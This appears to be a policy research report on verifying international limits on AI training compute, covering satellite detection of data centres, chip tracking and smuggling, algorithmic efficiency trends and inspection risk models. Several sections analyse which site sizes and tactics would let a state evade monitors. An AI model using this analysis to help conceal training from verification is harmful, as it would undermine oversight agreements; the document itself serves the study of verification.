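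Epoch AI's researchers look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories seldom have all three. The researchers also count the fans to estimate a site's power. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and from these they calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A local permit listed almost exactly the same capacity. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, but they can be far off if it misidentifies the equipment. It once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

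The method also works in China, at least for a site that the public already knows about. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from satellite images, that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for computing. Epoch AI judged that one of the site's buildings was running, partly because moving fans had left coloured marks in an image.

But the catalogue doesn't test how well anyone could find a secret site, because a government would not announce where it was. The researchers find most sites through company announcements, news reports and existing databases, then confirm them with images. For example, they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, so they looked there for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana.

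The missing 54% may still be visible to satellites. Epoch AI mostly catalogues large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it says it may miss many below 100 MW. New construction also keeps adding to the total. In September, the catalogue covered an estimated 44% with 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Adding 13 more sites raised that to only about 46% in December. Both estimates are rough, and the 90% range for December is 30% to 79%.

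Amazon's standard data-centre building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, yet it has none of the obvious outdoor cooling fans that are usual at large sites. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

Cryptocurrency mines can also look like AI data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image of a 700 MW mine at a resolution of 3.5 metres. Such an image can show that a site is running, but not whether the heat comes from mining or from training a model.

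The time needed to build a very large site gives monitors longer to respond, which matters under the standard of effective verification discussed earlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* reports that the sites it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs, so monitors could notice such a site before it trained anything.

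### Sites with 10,000 chips

A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, less than a third of a football pitch, but it has to get rid of 10 MW of heat. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A row of large towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to investigate.

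Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence that this works in practice is a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which picks out data centres from satellite images. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

The results fit what one would expect from the cooling equipment, but they don't show that the limit is 10 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the software might work well at 5 MW. Four misses are also weak evidence, since software that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on one open study, which shows that detection is possible at that size but not that it is impossible at smaller sizes.

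They also don't report how often the software mistook other buildings for data centres. Monitors would need to know this false-alarm rate before relying on the software, because software that flagged every building would find every data centre but be useless.

How much computing power a 10 MW site can support depends on how efficient its chips are. At the ratio of computing speed to power in Memphis, 10 MW supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 4,800 at the ratio in Inner Mongolia. Because China's chips are less efficient, a Chinese site needs more power for the same amount of computing, which makes it easier to see. This advantage for those monitoring will shrink as the chips improve.

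Electricity records are of limited help in finding a hidden data centre. A data centre draws almost the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. An electricity company can easily notice a steady load of 10 MW, but cryptocurrency mines, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also run around the clock. Monitors would also need access to the company's records, which in a rival country usually means asking the government they suspect.

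### Sites with 1,000 chips or fewer

At 1 MW, operators usually use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These are long boxes that stand on the roof or beside the building, and hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices use the same kind. About 3% of the several million commercial buildings in the United States have central chillers, which is more than 100,000 buildings.

Aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across and can see a building from the side. Koopmanschap and Barten rate aerial photographs as partly useful for detecting a facility with 1,000 chips, a size at which they expect satellite images to fail. But a sharper picture of a common chiller doesn't show what is inside the building, and a government can refuse to let foreign aircraft fly overhead.

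A site with 100 chips needs only the kind of air-conditioning unit that 43% of American commercial buildings have. Its power use is also ordinary, since telephone exchanges and shops with large refrigerators draw 100 kW continuously. Neither images nor electricity records would give monitors a good reason to pick it out.

Ground sensors can pick up noise, vibrations from fans and compressors, and electromagnetic signals from the computers. They may be especially useful for underground sites hidden from cameras. They have to be close to the building, however, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country. Internet traffic is a weak clue, because most of the data that chips exchange during training never leaves the site.

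### How false alarms multiply

Suppose that one hidden site exists and that a detection method always flags it, but also flags 1% of other sites by mistake. The chance that a flagged site is the hidden one is then

1 / (1 + 0.01 × number of other sites)

The table applies this to the ends of Pilz and Heim's two ranges. The last column assumes that monitors also use a second method, equally accurate and fully independent of the first, and investigate only the sites that both methods flag.

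| Other sites | Size | False alarms | Chance that a flagged site is the hidden one | Chance if two methods flag it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 335 | Above 10 MW | 3 | 23% | 97% |
| 1,325 | Above 10 MW | 13 | 7% | 88% |
| 10,000 | Above 0.1 MW | 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 30,000 | Above 0.1 MW | 300 | 0.3% | 25% |

The 1% is an illustration, since nobody has measured it for a real search. The counts are uncertain too. Pilz and Heim give their range for sites above 10 MW as a 70% confidence interval, and Koopmanschap and Barten think the range is probably too low because the study missed Chinese sites and some sites that companies run for their own use. The counts also include only data centres, but monitors would have to consider hospitals and factories.

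Inspectors could manage thirteen false alarms if they could visit each site, though the dispute over inspections in the test-ban talks suggests that states might not agree even to that many visits. A suspicious government would find three hundred visits much harder to accept, and inspectors would find ordinary businesses at most of the sites.

The last column, which suggests that a second method could solve most of the problem, probably overstates the improvement. Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and electricity records as independent, but a cryptocurrency mine has large cooling equipment because it uses a lot of power, so a mine that caused a false alarm with one method would often cause one with the other.

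The calculation also assumes that each method always flags the hidden site. If each flagged it only 80% of the time, both would flag it 64% of the time, so monitors who waited for both would miss it 36% of the time. The assumption is even less realistic for small sites, since Clymer's software found none of the four small sites in its sample.

### What purchase records and people can add

Someone who can't see a site may still know who bought the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to specific companies. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were counted under China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Yet Epoch AI's catalogue of sites then covered only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. The newer figure of 46% measures computing capacity, not chips, so comparing the two doesn't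 show exactly how much the catalogue has improved.

The "traced" chips here are assigned to owners by estimate, not tracked by serial number as they would be in a register. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the group divides estimated sales among buyers using company reports, analysts' estimates and news of large purchases. The method works best for a few giant buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. Even so, an error of 1% in the worldwide total would be about 200,000 chips, enough for 20 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

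Smuggled chips are a further problem because the ownership estimates leave them out of China's total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all China's AI computing capacity, and enough for 66 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each or 6,600 sites of 100.

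Many of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, and the Chinese government may know where they are. But under an agreement, American monitors would have no reliable list to check China's declaration against. Smuggled chips also weaken Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that about a million chips are unaccounted for, because some of the chips in the "traced" total may no longer be with the company that bought them.

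Records can show that chips have gone missing. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Evidence like this could justify a wider investigation, but inspectors couldn't use it to identify the building where the chips are held.

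People can sometimes reveal where a hidden facility is. Baker and colleagues propose staff interviews and government intelligence work, in addition to whistleblower programmes. The usefulness of interviews depends on how well the people involved can lie. Intelligence agencies can work without the permission of the state they are investigating, but other countries may find it hard to check their reports. An agency might be certain it had found a hidden site but be unable to convince others, perhaps because sharing the proof would expose an informant.

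Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as a less robust supplement to these methods, while Koopmanschap and Barten rely on them most at 10,000 chips. The two groups disagree less than it appears, because Baker and colleagues want methods that work against a state determined to cheat. A small site leaves fewer traces whichever method monitors use.

### Sites that a state deliberately conceals

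Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state were actively concealing them. They think hiding 100,000 would be difficult, and they stress that very little research exists on what a determined state could do. Their conclusion leaves open whether a state would be likely to succeed and whether its leaders would feel confident enough to try.

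Intelligence agencies may be able to find considerably smaller facilities than the published research suggests. They have satellites, informants and intercepted messages that outside researchers lack, and they can watch a suspicious place for years. Nobody can tell from public evidence how small a site they could find. Governments may prefer to keep that limit secret, since a state that doesn't know it has to worry that a site of any size could be found.

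Sites in this range are large enough to exceed even the 10^27 FLOP thresholds within months or a few years, so monitors can't be certain of catching a concealed breach of any threshold proposed so far. They would still have a fair chance of catching one, and a good chance if it weren't concealed.

The chance of finding a hidden facility falls unevenly as the threshold drops. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP reduces the smallest relevant site from 10,000 chips to 1,000, where satellite images stop being reliable. Lowering it again to 10^24 reduces the site to 100 chips, but images have already lost most of their value by then. Difficulty of monitoring is therefore a weaker reason to choose 10^25 over 10^24 than to choose 10^26 over 10^25, although going down to 10^24 still makes it harder to find informants and to keep track of every chip.

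Because of these limits, some researchers put less weight on searching for hidden facilities. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend monitoring both chips and data centres but expect tracking chips to be more reliable, partly because developers will increasingly be able to spread one training run over several sites.

### Finding a site and showing what it computes

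A satellite can reveal a building and give some idea of its power, but a training threshold applies to the computing done by the chips inside. Baker and colleagues therefore separate searching for hidden sites from accounting for the computing at known ones. Even at the large sites in its catalogue, Epoch AI often doesn't know which company is using the chips or how many it uses.

Suppose inspectors find an undeclared site with 10,000 H100s that has been running for six months. At the usual settings, it could have performed about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to break a ban at 10^26. But it could instead have spent the six months answering customers' questions with an existing model. The number of chips limits how much computing the owner could have done, but doesn't show how much of it was training.

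A duty to declare clusters, like the one in the MIRI draft, avoids this problem because an undeclared site is itself a breach. Without such a duty, inspectors would need logs, saved copies of models or staff testimony to prove a breach, and the owner may have destroyed the records before they arrived.

Monitoring a site over time is more promising than reconstructing its past activity. Power use alone is weak evidence of training when a state is trying to deceive the monitors, but Scher and Thiergart think it could become more useful if inspectors had temporary access to the site's code. The inspectors could then record what the site's normal work looks like and compare later measurements with that record.

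## How fast a fixed threshold loses its meaning

A violator needs about 10,000 chips to exceed 10^26 FLOP in four months, and a hidden site of that size is roughly the smallest that monitors can expect to find. If 10^26 FLOP is also the least compute that could produce a dangerous model, a ban on training above that level would at first be both safe and fairly easy to monitor. It would stay easy to monitor, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a dangerous model could eventually be trained without exceeding the threshold.

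### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled in a year. Better designs, training procedures and data all contribute.

Nobody can directly observe the gain from better methods, because developers usually increase their compute at the same time. One way to estimate it is to pick a level of performance, find the models that each reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a trend line to them. Another is to fit a formula to many models at once and attribute to better methods any improvement that compute doesn't explain.

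For some time the usual estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), was that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the underlying result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, based on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. This is equivalent to a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses that range, rounded to 2 to 6. But the estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the gains developers have since made in post-training.

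In December 2025 two new estimates came out higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training FLOP, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models within three of Meta's Llama families, since Meta had trained each family with the same methods but different amounts of compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

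e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year

The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives a factor of 20. The full range is 1 to 50.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher of MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure the yearly fall in the least compute needed to reach each of several test scores. The median fall was by a factor of 16 per year, and an average that gave more weight to scores with more data was about 60. Results for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000. Scher's own best guess is 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

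He also checked the result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year.

### Catching up and moving ahead

The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues mainly ask how much improved methods help the most advanced developers. Scher asks how soon others can reach the same level with less compute. This is easier because they can learn from existing models, such as through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capability with 3% of its training compute.

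Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the paper that estimated 6, thinks Scher's method overestimates progress. Developers increasingly train their models to do well on popular tests, and some test questions leak into the training data. Newer models also spend longer reasoning about each question, so their training compute is only part of the compute needed for a good answer. But Shah agrees that 3 is too low for catching up. For the following year, Shah's central forecast was about 13 and Scher's was 20.

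The relevant rate depends on the threshold's purpose. If a ban is meant to stop a capability that no model yet has, the estimate of 6 is the better guide, because a violator has no stronger model to imitate. Scher's figure of 60 is more useful as a warning of how soon small groups could match a dangerous model that somebody else has already trained. It is a poor guide to how soon a secret project could build the first superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP.

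### What later research adds

In his Epoch AI article, Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and 2025 estimates, gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He also lists serious problems with the evidence, including his earlier work's assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Correcting for this might make the rate as much as nine times slower.

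The assumption is wrong. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, even after controlling for developer and release date. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that gap equals about two years of progress. A threshold therefore allows some developers much more capable models than others from the day it takes effect.

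Some evidence suggests that better methods help large training runs more than small ones. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed recent improvements from small models one by one and measured how much more compute the models then needed. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency at small scale, while the 2024 estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the rest seems to come from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In their experiments, its advantage over the older design grew from 8-fold to 29-fold as they trained better models with more compute.

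This result is only limited evidence that a low threshold would keep its meaning longer by stopping developers from running their methods at the scale where those methods help most. The experiments used less than about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the MIRI threshold, so they don't show that progress would be slow just below 10^24. They also leave out most of the gains from better data and post-training.

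Mertens and colleagues find that, among major developers, the compute needed for a fairly low score on a test of general knowledge fell 50-fold, from about 10^23 FLOP to a few times 10^21. At the frontier, however, they attribute 80% to 90% of performance to the amount of compute. A cap on compute should therefore hold back the best models more than it stops others from catching up.

The speed also depends on the ability. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that developers can expect from a given amount of pre-training. On four of six tests, the estimates for earlier models also held for later ones, but in mathematics the attainable score kept rising. So a fixed threshold may lose its meaning quickly for some dangerous abilities and slowly for others.

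### From efficiency to chips

If the compute needed for a capability falls by the same factor each year, the time until it has fallen by a given amount is

years = ln(total fall) / ln(yearly factor)

The table applies this to the estimates. After the tenfold fall, a violator needs 10,000 chips instead of 100,000 for a run of the same length.

| Yearly factor | Tenfold fall (100,000 chips to 10,000) | Hundredfold fall (10^26 FLOP to 10^24) | Thousandfold fall (10^27 FLOP to 10^24) |
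|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

If the number of chips needed for the same result falls sixfold each year, a violator who needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 in about 15 months, and satellites can't reliably find a site that small.

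The table's figures for longer periods are less reliable because they extend short trends into the future. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 60-fold each year, a requirement of 10^26 FLOP would drop to about 10^17 after five years, which one H100 performs in roughly two minutes. Nobody has reason to expect a drop that large. The decline probably slows once developers have used up the easy savings, though no one knows when.

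### Better chips and more of them

The limit for finding a hidden site is about 10 MW of power, and a site drawing that much can do more computing each year because chips become more efficient. NVIDIA's A100 (2020) performs about 0.8 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s per watt, the H100 (2022) about 1.4 trillion, and the B200 (2024) about 2.25 trillion, an improvement of about 30% a year.

At that rate, 10 MW, which supports 12,000 H100-equivalents at the Memphis site's efficiency, would support about 45,000 in five years. The gains from better chips and better methods multiply. If methods improve sixfold a year, the power needed for a given capability falls from 100 MW to 10 MW in 1.1 years instead of 1.3. If methods stopped improving, better chips alone would take almost nine years to achieve the same reduction.

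A hidden site gains from new chips only if its owner can get them. If inspectors track every chip from the factory, the owner has to use old hardware, and the power needed for a given amount of computing stays about the same.

The total number of chips matters too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which two rival countries stop advancing AI but keep adding compute, which doubles every six months. At the start, the weaker country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the frozen frontier. Two years into the pause, it would need 5.7 months, which would leave its rival less time to respond.

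In the main example, cooperation stops being worth the cost of monitoring after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. These figures are only illustrative because they depend on each country's assumed costs and gains. The more robust general point is that a pause becomes easier to break if countries keep building data centres while it lasts.

### Post-training and inference

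OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. It has not published the training compute of either, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The best models' scores normally rise by that much in about a year. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifth as much training compute as xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and performed about as well.

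OpenAI achieved this largely by using more post-training to improve the model's reasoning. A legal threshold can include the FLOP used for post-training, but they count the same as any others, even when they add far more capability. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models improved on hard science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with about 10 times more training compute. At 6 times a year, other improvements would take 15 months to produce the same gain. Companies publish so little about post-training that nobody has a reliable estimate of how fast it is improving.

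A cap below GPT-4.5's compute might still have delayed GPT-5, if GPT-5 benefited from a larger model that the cap would have ruled out. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled o3, an earlier reasoning model, from GPT-4.5.

Inference also weakens the link between training FLOP and capability, because an owner can get better answers from an existing model by letting it work for longer, and a training threshold doesn't restrict this. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He estimates that the best freely available models take up about 1 terabyte, which would fit in the memory of the largest cluster that owners could leave undeclared under the MIRI draft.

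Some dangerous uses may still need a lot of inference. Barnett points out that these might be possible only at large sites, which inspectors would already be monitoring. Monitoring would help against an owner who needs to run thousands of copies of a model at once, but not against one who needs a single good answer.

### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

States could allow for better methods by agreeing in advance to lower the threshold every year. If they started at 10^26 FLOP and divided by 6 each year, they would reach about 5 × 10^23 after three years and 10^22 after five.

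The two governments would have to choose the rate without knowing the true one. If they divided the threshold by 3 each year and the compute needed for a dangerous model fell by a factor of 6 each year, the threshold would be 16 times too high after four years. If they divided it by 6 and the true factor was 3, they would ban many harmless models and inspect sites that posed no danger. They could revise the schedule as evidence came in, but that evidence depends on how much compute models used, which companies often keep secret, and the governments might well disagree about it.

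States also couldn't keep lowering the threshold forever. Barnett expects rules based on compute to become infeasible if someone can train a catastrophically dangerous model on one consumer graphics card. A card with a tenth of an H100's speed performs about 10^21 FLOP in four months. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, such a card could train one in four months after about 10 years if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, or after about six years if it falls by a factor of 6.

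### Restricting research

MIRI would try to slow the improvement of methods. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep a compute limit effective for decades. Steady progress would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous. A single discovery could also bring years of progress at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. Inspectors might anticipate steady progress but could have little warning of such a jump. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute than any threshold allows.

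The draft would forbid research that makes general AI more capable or that helps people evade monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could interview them regularly. Barnett adds that a government would find it hard to recruit leading researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing.

A secret research group is still harder to find than a secret data centre, because it needs no large building or power supply. Barnett concedes that states might refuse inspectors access to classified research, and that researchers could move to countries outside the agreement. If AI systems learned to do the research themselves, watching human researchers would achieve much less.

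The restrictions would also have to cover more than algorithms. Epoch AI attributes much of the recent progress to better data, and the companies that produce this data employ many people who would not think of themselves as AI researchers. One such company, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. A rule that stopped this work would affect a large industry, but one that exempted it might let much of the progress continue.

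A compute limit might itself push researchers towards more efficient methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past progress may have favoured large training runs because developers expected to keep scaling up. Under a lasting limit, they might learn to get much more out of small runs. This is conjecture, but it is a reason not to assume that progress below the limit would simply slow down.

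The cap should at least make secret research less productive. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A group with 16 chips would have trouble telling which of its ideas would work at large scale. Research restrictions and chip limits therefore support each other, and secret research would be most dangerous in a country that also had a large hidden site.

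### Preparing defences

Governments could also accept that the threshold will lose its meaning and use the time until then to prepare. If amateurs will be able to train a model that helps design viruses three years from now, governments could spend those years improving vaccines and checking orders for synthetic DNA. Software companies could use existing models to find and fix weaknesses before better models help attackers exploit them. This approach needs no new inspections and would be useful even if the forecasts were wrong.

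Scher and colleagues support such work but don't think it is enough. In some fields attack takes far fewer resources than defence, and they give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defence can eventually win, attackers may have the advantage until everyone has repaired their systems. A superintelligence might also invent weapons nobody had prepared for. Their argument is strongest for superintelligence. For the more limited dangers of the next few years, a delay of even two or three years could save many lives.

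### Whether a high threshold only postpones the problem

A high threshold spares inspectors from searching for small sites at first, but they will have to search for them later if states have to keep lowering it. If the threshold had to fall by a factor of 6 each year, one that started at 10^27 FLOP would reach MIRI's 10^24 in about four years.

That is correct if methods keep improving, but a low threshold eventually fails too. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and states ban training runs above 10^24. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year, a developer could train that model legally after 2.6 years, unless states lowered the threshold again and searched for even smaller sites.

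The delay under a high threshold is useful if monitoring improves in the meantime. Governments could register chips before they spread further, and inspectors could gain experience at large sites. But technology for monitoring small sites is unlikely to arrive in time. On the estimate given earlier, secure controls built into chips would not be widely used before mid-2032. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP in January 2027, by mid-2032 it would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, and about 5 × 10^21 if it falls by a factor of 6.

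A high threshold may also lose its meaning sooner, because it lets developers keep training large models, which others can use to train small ones. The faster catch-up rates then become more relevant. A low threshold stops new large models from appearing, although people could still learn from the old ones.

If research restrictions worked, a threshold of 10^26 that was safe at the start would remain safe for years, and inspectors could concentrate on sites they have a fair chance of finding. The main remaining reason to choose 10^24 would be doubt about whether 10^26 was safe initially.

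## What a limit is worth when some breaches go unseen

A government that doubts whether 10^26 FLOP is safe may want a ban at 10^24, even though monitors would miss many of the small sites that could break it. The case for the lower limit depends on how much a partly enforced ban achieves.

A high threshold makes compliance easier to confirm. If monitors search for hidden sites with 10,000 chips and find none, they have fairly good evidence that nobody is breaking a ban at 10^26 FLOP, but little evidence that nobody is breaking a ban at 10^24.

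Monitors are as likely to find a large site, such as one with 100,000 chips, under a low threshold as under a high one. A low threshold also makes smaller runs illegal, and monitors will catch some of those.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers attempt one large run and four small ones, and that monitors catch 90% of illegal large runs and 25% of illegal small ones. Under a high threshold, only the large run is illegal, so monitors catch 90% of breaches. Under a low threshold, all five runs are illegal, and monitors catch 1.9 of them on average, or 38%. The detection rate is much lower, but monitors stop one more run on average. The three small runs they miss would also have gone ahead under the high threshold, because they would have been legal.

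### What a low threshold costs

Extending a ban to small runs takes more inspectors, even at sites they already know about. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) shows that an auditor who checks a random 10% of records has a better than 99% chance of picking at least one bad record if there are fifty, but only a 10% chance if there is one. Similarly, a random check of chips is more likely to expose a run that used thousands of them than one that used a few.

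*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine to catch a forbidden run. In Shavit's scheme, each chip saves a record of the model it holds in memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask the owner to account for each record. The table scales his figures to 20 million H100s, roughly the world's stock of advanced AI chips, and shows what inspectors would need for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. It assumes that each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year.

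| Training threshold | Chips to examine each year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 15,000 | 15 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 150,000 | 150 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 million | 1,500 |

For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) estimates that they examine about 140,000 items a year. Two large governments could afford 1,500 inspectors if they thought the danger was serious. A bigger obstacle is that Shavit's scheme needs secure logging, which many existing chips can't support, and covers only chips that inspectors know about.

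If the states paid for only 150 inspectors, the chance of catching a run at the 10^24 level would fall from 90% to about 21%. The chance of catching one at the 10^25 level would stay at 90%, because the same random sample serves for both. Visits to suspicious buildings do involve a trade-off, because a team that spends a week at a cold store can't spend it at a larger site. Inspectors can limit this problem by visiting the largest sites first.

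False accusations are harder to avoid. A search for small sites produces more false alarms, and the chance of at least one serious false accusation grows over time. If an honest government has a 0.5% chance of facing one each month, it has an 11% chance of facing at least one in two years and a 45% chance in ten. A rival that believed the accusation might abandon the agreement.

The accused government would have to show inspectors more to clear itself. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about military affairs, describes how demands for checks could escalate. Each extra check may expose valuable secrets, but withholding information leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more checks.

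Frequent breaches could also destroy trust. If inspectors kept finding undeclared chips in laboratories and warehouses, each government might conclude that the other wasn't trying to enforce the ban, even if most of the owners were only careless.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how these considerations fit together:

risk = danger from permitted runs + (chance of an attempted breach × chance that monitors miss it × danger if they miss it)

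"Danger" here means the chance of a catastrophe. None of the numbers in the table is an estimate.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Danger from permitted runs | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of an attempted breach | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that monitors miss it | 10% | 50% |
| Danger if they miss it | 50% | 30% |
| Total risk | 11% | 6.5% |

A breach is more likely under the low threshold because more people can commit one, but it is less dangerous on average because many of the illegal runs are small. Monitors miss half of the breaches, compared with a tenth under the high threshold, but the low threshold is still much safer. Even if they missed every breach, the total would be 2% + 30% × 30% = 11%, the same as under the high threshold.

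The high threshold becomes the safer one if permitted runs are less dangerous. If those runs carry a 3% risk under the high threshold and 0.5% under the low one, with everything else unchanged, the total risks are 4% and 5%. The low threshold would then be safer only if monitors missed fewer than about 39% of breaches.

This reversal assumes that secrecy makes banned runs more dangerous, or that the ban provokes runs nobody would otherwise have attempted. Compared with the high threshold, the low one removes 2.5 percentage points of danger from permitted runs and adds 3.5 points from undetected breaches. But most of the additional breaches are runs that would have been legal under the high threshold, so without one of those two effects, the low threshold could not be worse overall.

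Training a model in secret can be more dangerous than training it openly. Developers who are hiding a project can't ask outsiders to test the model, and a secret military programme may take risks that a company would avoid. A violator also gains an advantage over rivals who comply, which it wouldn't have if everyone could train the same model openly. Someone who wants a high threshold because it is easier to monitor needs an argument of this kind, because it isn't enough to show that monitors would miss more breaches under a low one.

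The formula also leaves out the benefits of the banned models and the danger that a false accusation leads to a conflict. Both count against the low threshold.

### How the chance of discovery adds up

A violator has to keep a site hidden for the whole training run. If monitors have the same chance of finding it every month, then

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − monthly chance)^months

| Monthly chance | 4 months | 1 year | 2 years |
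|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 22% | 38% |
| 5% | 19% | 46% | 71% |
| 10% | 34% | 72% | 92% |
| 30% | 76% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A violator can use fewer chips to attract less attention, but the run then takes longer, which gives monitors more time to find it. Suppose monitors have a 30% chance each month of finding a site with 10,000 H100s and a 2% chance of finding one with 1,000. The larger site needs 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, which gives monitors a 74% chance of finding it. The smaller site needs more than three years, so monitors still have a 54% chance of finding it.

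Shavit finds that in random checks of known chips, the two effects almost cancel out. Stretching a run over a longer period improves the violator's chance of escaping by less than 5%. In a search for hidden sites, a smaller site probably helps the violator more, because the usual signs of a data centre are much weaker below 10 MW.

Small sites can also reach a low threshold quickly. A hundred chips reach 10^24 FLOP in 116 days, and monitors with a 2% chance of finding them each month would have only a 7% chance of finding them before then.

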